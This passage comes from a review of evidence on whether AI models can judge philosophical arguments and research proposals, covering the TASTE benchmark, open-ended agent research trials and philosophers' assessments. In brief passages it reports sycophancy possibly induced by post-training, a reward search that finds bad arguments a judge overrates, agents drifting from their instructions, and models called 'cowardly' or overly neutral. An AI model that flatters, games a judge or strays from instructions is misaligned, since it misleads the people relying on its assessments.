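It isn't clear which stage of training gives models their ability to rate arguments. In the 2025 tests, more capable models tended to score higher, but letting models reason before answering did not usually help. Reinforcement learning mostly trains that kind of reasoning, so this result hints that the ability came more from pretraining. Cooper and colleagues also suggest that post-training might damage the ability, because training a model to please users could make its judgments sycophantic and safety training could make it reluctant to question widely accepted ideas. They did not test either suggestion by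 comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

The index doesn't yet measure how well models write arguments, which is a different skill from rating them. The researchers' method for measuring this is to have one model write a new critique of a position and a second model rate it after seeing the experts' ratings of existing critiques. They find these automated ratings fairly accurate. But if developers used the ratings as a reward, they would face the problem Dai described, in which a search for highly rated arguments also finds bad ones that the judge overrates.

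### Choosing between research proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) studied judgment in AI safety research, a neighbouring field where experts also lack quick feedback. It tested whether models can tell which of two research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers scored each proposal independently, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

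The researchers disagreed a lot. The table shows how often one researcher's preference matched the preferences of the two researchers in the other discussion pair, who had read the same proposals. Guessing would match 50% of the time.

| Preferences included | Agreement |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| Only those with strong confidence, before discussion | 59% |
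| Only those with strong confidence, after discussion | 68% |

Discussion raised agreement only where researchers said they were strongly confident. Baig and colleagues kept confident post-discussion preferences where the scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers would choose the same proposal 77% of the time.

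Models chose it between about 41% and 60% of the time. Fable 5 did best, and most of the others were close to chance. The standard error for guessing on 92 pairs is about 5 percentage points, so 60% is only about two standard errors above chance. If all 19 models in the comparison had guessed independently, there would be roughly a 40% chance that at least one scored that high. But Fable 5 improved steadily from 48% to 60% as it was given more time to reason, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

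General ability doesn't guarantee a good score. Baig and colleagues point out that Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol performed near chance even though both are among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

A model without any taste should score about 50%, so a score reliably below that would mean that the model prefers what the experts reject. Baig and colleagues found a bias that could have this effect. Opus 4.6 had written each proposal in response to a question, and models focused on how well the proposal answered it, even though the rubric told raters not to. Fable 5 was right on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions. Since it scored 60% overall, it must have been right on only about a quarter of the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. When the researchers removed the question from the prompt, models improved on those 18 pairs by 17 percentage points.

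This bias looks like an effect of post-training, which rewards models for answering the question they are given. The bias would also explain why a model with some of the relevant ability can still score below chance.

Swapping the order of the two proposals also changed the probabilities models gave by up to 25 percentage points, much as the order of two trolley cases changes philosophers' verdicts. When the prompt included examples of researchers' past preferences, models often predicted a researcher's choice from the techniques that researcher tended to like, without assessing the proposals.

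Readers of *TASTE* on LessWrong questioned its comparison of models with researchers. The researchers, unlike the models, talked to each other before giving their final scores. One of the test's creators replied that a model can use its reasoning time in place of a discussion, but conceded that it would be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have had a discussion. Another reader calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion.

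These researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion, which also limits what a model could have learned from their writing. Learning what makes an argument valid would do very little to help a model predict even a critic who is right 60% of the time. If most written opinions about research proposals are as noisy as these researchers' judgments, pretraining can hardly teach a model to judge proposals well.

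### When results can be measured

AI systems do much better when they can try many ideas and easily check the results. In a 2026 report quoted by Cooper and colleagues, the AI evaluator METR describes agents as exceptionally strong on such problems, based on its own results and public anecdotes. But it finds their judgment and reliability significantly worse than those of human experts. *TasteVal* (2026) finds that the best model has better taste than experts in experimental research where results can be measured.

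An agent that can measure its results needs less judgment, because it can try ideas and drop the bad ones. These successes are therefore weak evidence about whether models could choose well without the measurements, as a philosopher has to.

Models have done worse at open-ended research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes a trial by Kirgis and colleagues, apparently the one behind the rejected papers that Kapoor and colleagues mention. AI agents had six days and thousands of dollars to work on the central questions of two unpublished papers. The human researchers who wrote those papers scored the results 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents managed the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. They misjudged what was good enough to publish and responded unimaginatively when a study's design turned out to be flawed. Some of their other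 faults, such as drifting from their instructions, had less to do with judgment.

Choosing a question may be harder for models than working out how to answer it. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) reports that the newest models design better studies than a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions.

*IdeaTaste* (2026) seems to point the other way. The study gave six models the literature of four research areas as it stood in 2025, then compared more than 90,000 of their proposals with what researchers in each area published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions of the human research but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But this measures resemblance to what people did next, whether or not that work was good. A brilliant proposal that nobody thought of would score badly, just as a philosopher's surprising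 answer scores badly in a test of how typical it sounds.

### Research taste as a stand-in for philosophical judgment

*TastyBench* defines research taste as the intuitions and good judgment that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions when there is no obvious way to find the right answer. This definition nearly fits philosophical judgment too. Experts in both research and philosophy rely on opinions they can't quickly check, and they often disagree.

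In one respect, research taste should still be easier to learn than judgment about philosophical theories. A safety researcher who prefers one proposal is partly predicting which project will produce something useful, and the projects that people carry out eventually provide some evidence. A philosopher who prefers one theory of knowledge to another makes no comparable prediction.

In another respect, assessing research proposals should be harder. Philosophers publish many arguments and criticisms of one another, whereas researchers mostly discuss unfinished proposals in private. A model could therefore learn a lot about assessing philosophical arguments from its training text and very little about assessing proposals.

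Opus 5 had the highest score on the Conceptual Reasoning Index but was near chance on TASTE, which suggests that a model can have one of the two abilities without the other. One of TASTE's creators, replying to readers, also doubts that training on one hard-to-verify test transfers very well to others, because models would probably be much stronger by now if it did. A poor score on TASTE is therefore weak evidence that a model is bad at philosophy. It is better evidence that the model is bad at deciding which problems and approaches deserve years of attention, a narrower part of philosophical work that LMCA doesn't test.

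### Philosophers' assessments of models

Professional philosophers have mostly judged models from their own experience. For *Language Models as Critical Thinking Tools* (2024), Ye, Moore and colleagues interviewed 21 philosophers from 14 American departments. Those who had hardly used a language model tried GPT-4 during the interview, on a philosophical topic of their choice.

None of the 21 philosophers thought that models could reliably help with work that needed critical thinking, though a few found them useful for teaching undergraduates or getting to know a topic. They called models "boring", "bland" and "cowardly". Their main complaints were that models were too neutral and detached to judge an idea, and too passive to contribute anything the user had not already asked for. They said they get much more from a colleague who listens charitably but will also push an idea forward.

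These complaints are mainly about the Assistant persona, so they may reflect post-training more than a lack of skill. They are also partly out of date, since GPT-4 is far behind the models of 2026, which usually take a side when asked for an essay. The complaint about passivity is harder to dismiss. Most of the philosophers' ideas had begun with a puzzle or tension they noticed in conversation or while reading. In every benchmark described above except *IdeaTaste* and Hall and Myers's, the researchers supply the puzzle.

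Blind expert grading of full-length AI-written philosophy would be better evidence, but it is hard to find. The experts who compared GPT-3's imitation of Daniel Dennett with Dennett's own answers saw only short answers from a model that is now very old. According to a comment by the philosopher Dan Kaufman, one philosopher submitted an AI-written piece to a journal that Kaufman calls PPA, which published it and later decided to ban such submissions. Publication shows that somebody at the journal thought the piece good enough to print, but not how much the philosopher contributed, how many weaker drafts came first, or whether the piece contained a new idea or skilfully arranged published ones.

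A proper trial would need many papers by people and by models on the same questions, with the prose rewritten so graders couldn't recognise the source. Graders from several schools would score the reasoning separately from the conclusion. Specialists would also search the literature for earlier versions of each argument, since graders might otherwise mistake recall for originality.

Kaufman doubts that such a trial would measure anything important. *Some skepticism about AI enthusiasm among philosophers* (August 2026) attacked colleagues who use AI in their research, and about fifty replies followed on the blog Leiter Reports. Kaufman argues that philosophers will never accumulate agreed truths, because credible disagreement on every significant subject has lasted for millennia. In Kaufman's view, philosophy is more like literature, so it matters whose outlook and voice a work expresses.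 Kaufman also thinks that software that cannot feel or care about anything can't help people understand beauty or obligation.

The philosopher David Wallace replied that the lasting disagreement is partly a selection effect. "Is matter made of atoms?" once counted as a philosophical question, but it left philosophy when scientists answered it. Wallace also distinguished the value of a philosophical work from the value of the process that produced it. If the value of *Elbow Room*, Dennett's book on free will, lies mostly in what readers get from it, then whether AI can do philosophy depends on whether it can produce texts that good. Wallace thinks it definitely can't yet and guesses, without much confidence, that it won't soon.

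Another participant, A.B. Jimenez-Cordero, expects models to excel at a large part of analytic philosophy as now practised. Philosophers take a claim, try objections until one works, revise the claim and try again. They may never learn which theory of mind is true, but they learn which versions fail and why. Jimenez-Cordero compares this to AI systems proving mathematical results by trying standard techniques relentlessly. The comparison assumes that a model can recognise when an objection has worked. In mathematics, a proof checker can verify the result, but in philosophy the model would have to rely on the kind of judgment that LMCA measures. The best models are still well below the experts' level of agreement on that measure.

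A mathematician who works in AI was more doubtful about the training, and couldn't think of any way to make models good at philosophy using the automatic grading that works for code and mathematics. As the mathematician understood it, having a second model grade the work helps only a little, because models are about as good at evaluating informal writing as they are at producing it. But the mathematician was reluctant to say models would never become good at philosophy, because they had already far exceeded the mathematician's expectations.

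In another reply, a commenter took up Kaufman's pile of truths and argued that AI might not discover whether consequentialism is true, but could establish many smaller results, such as that one view has an unexpected consequence or that two views are incompatible. A completed philosophy would then look like a group of mathematical systems whose theorems depend on the axioms a person adopts. Fable 5's score of 98% on DTBench suggests that models can already do some of this work in decision theory. Choosing the axioms is more like answering the 130 questions that DTBench's creators left unscored.
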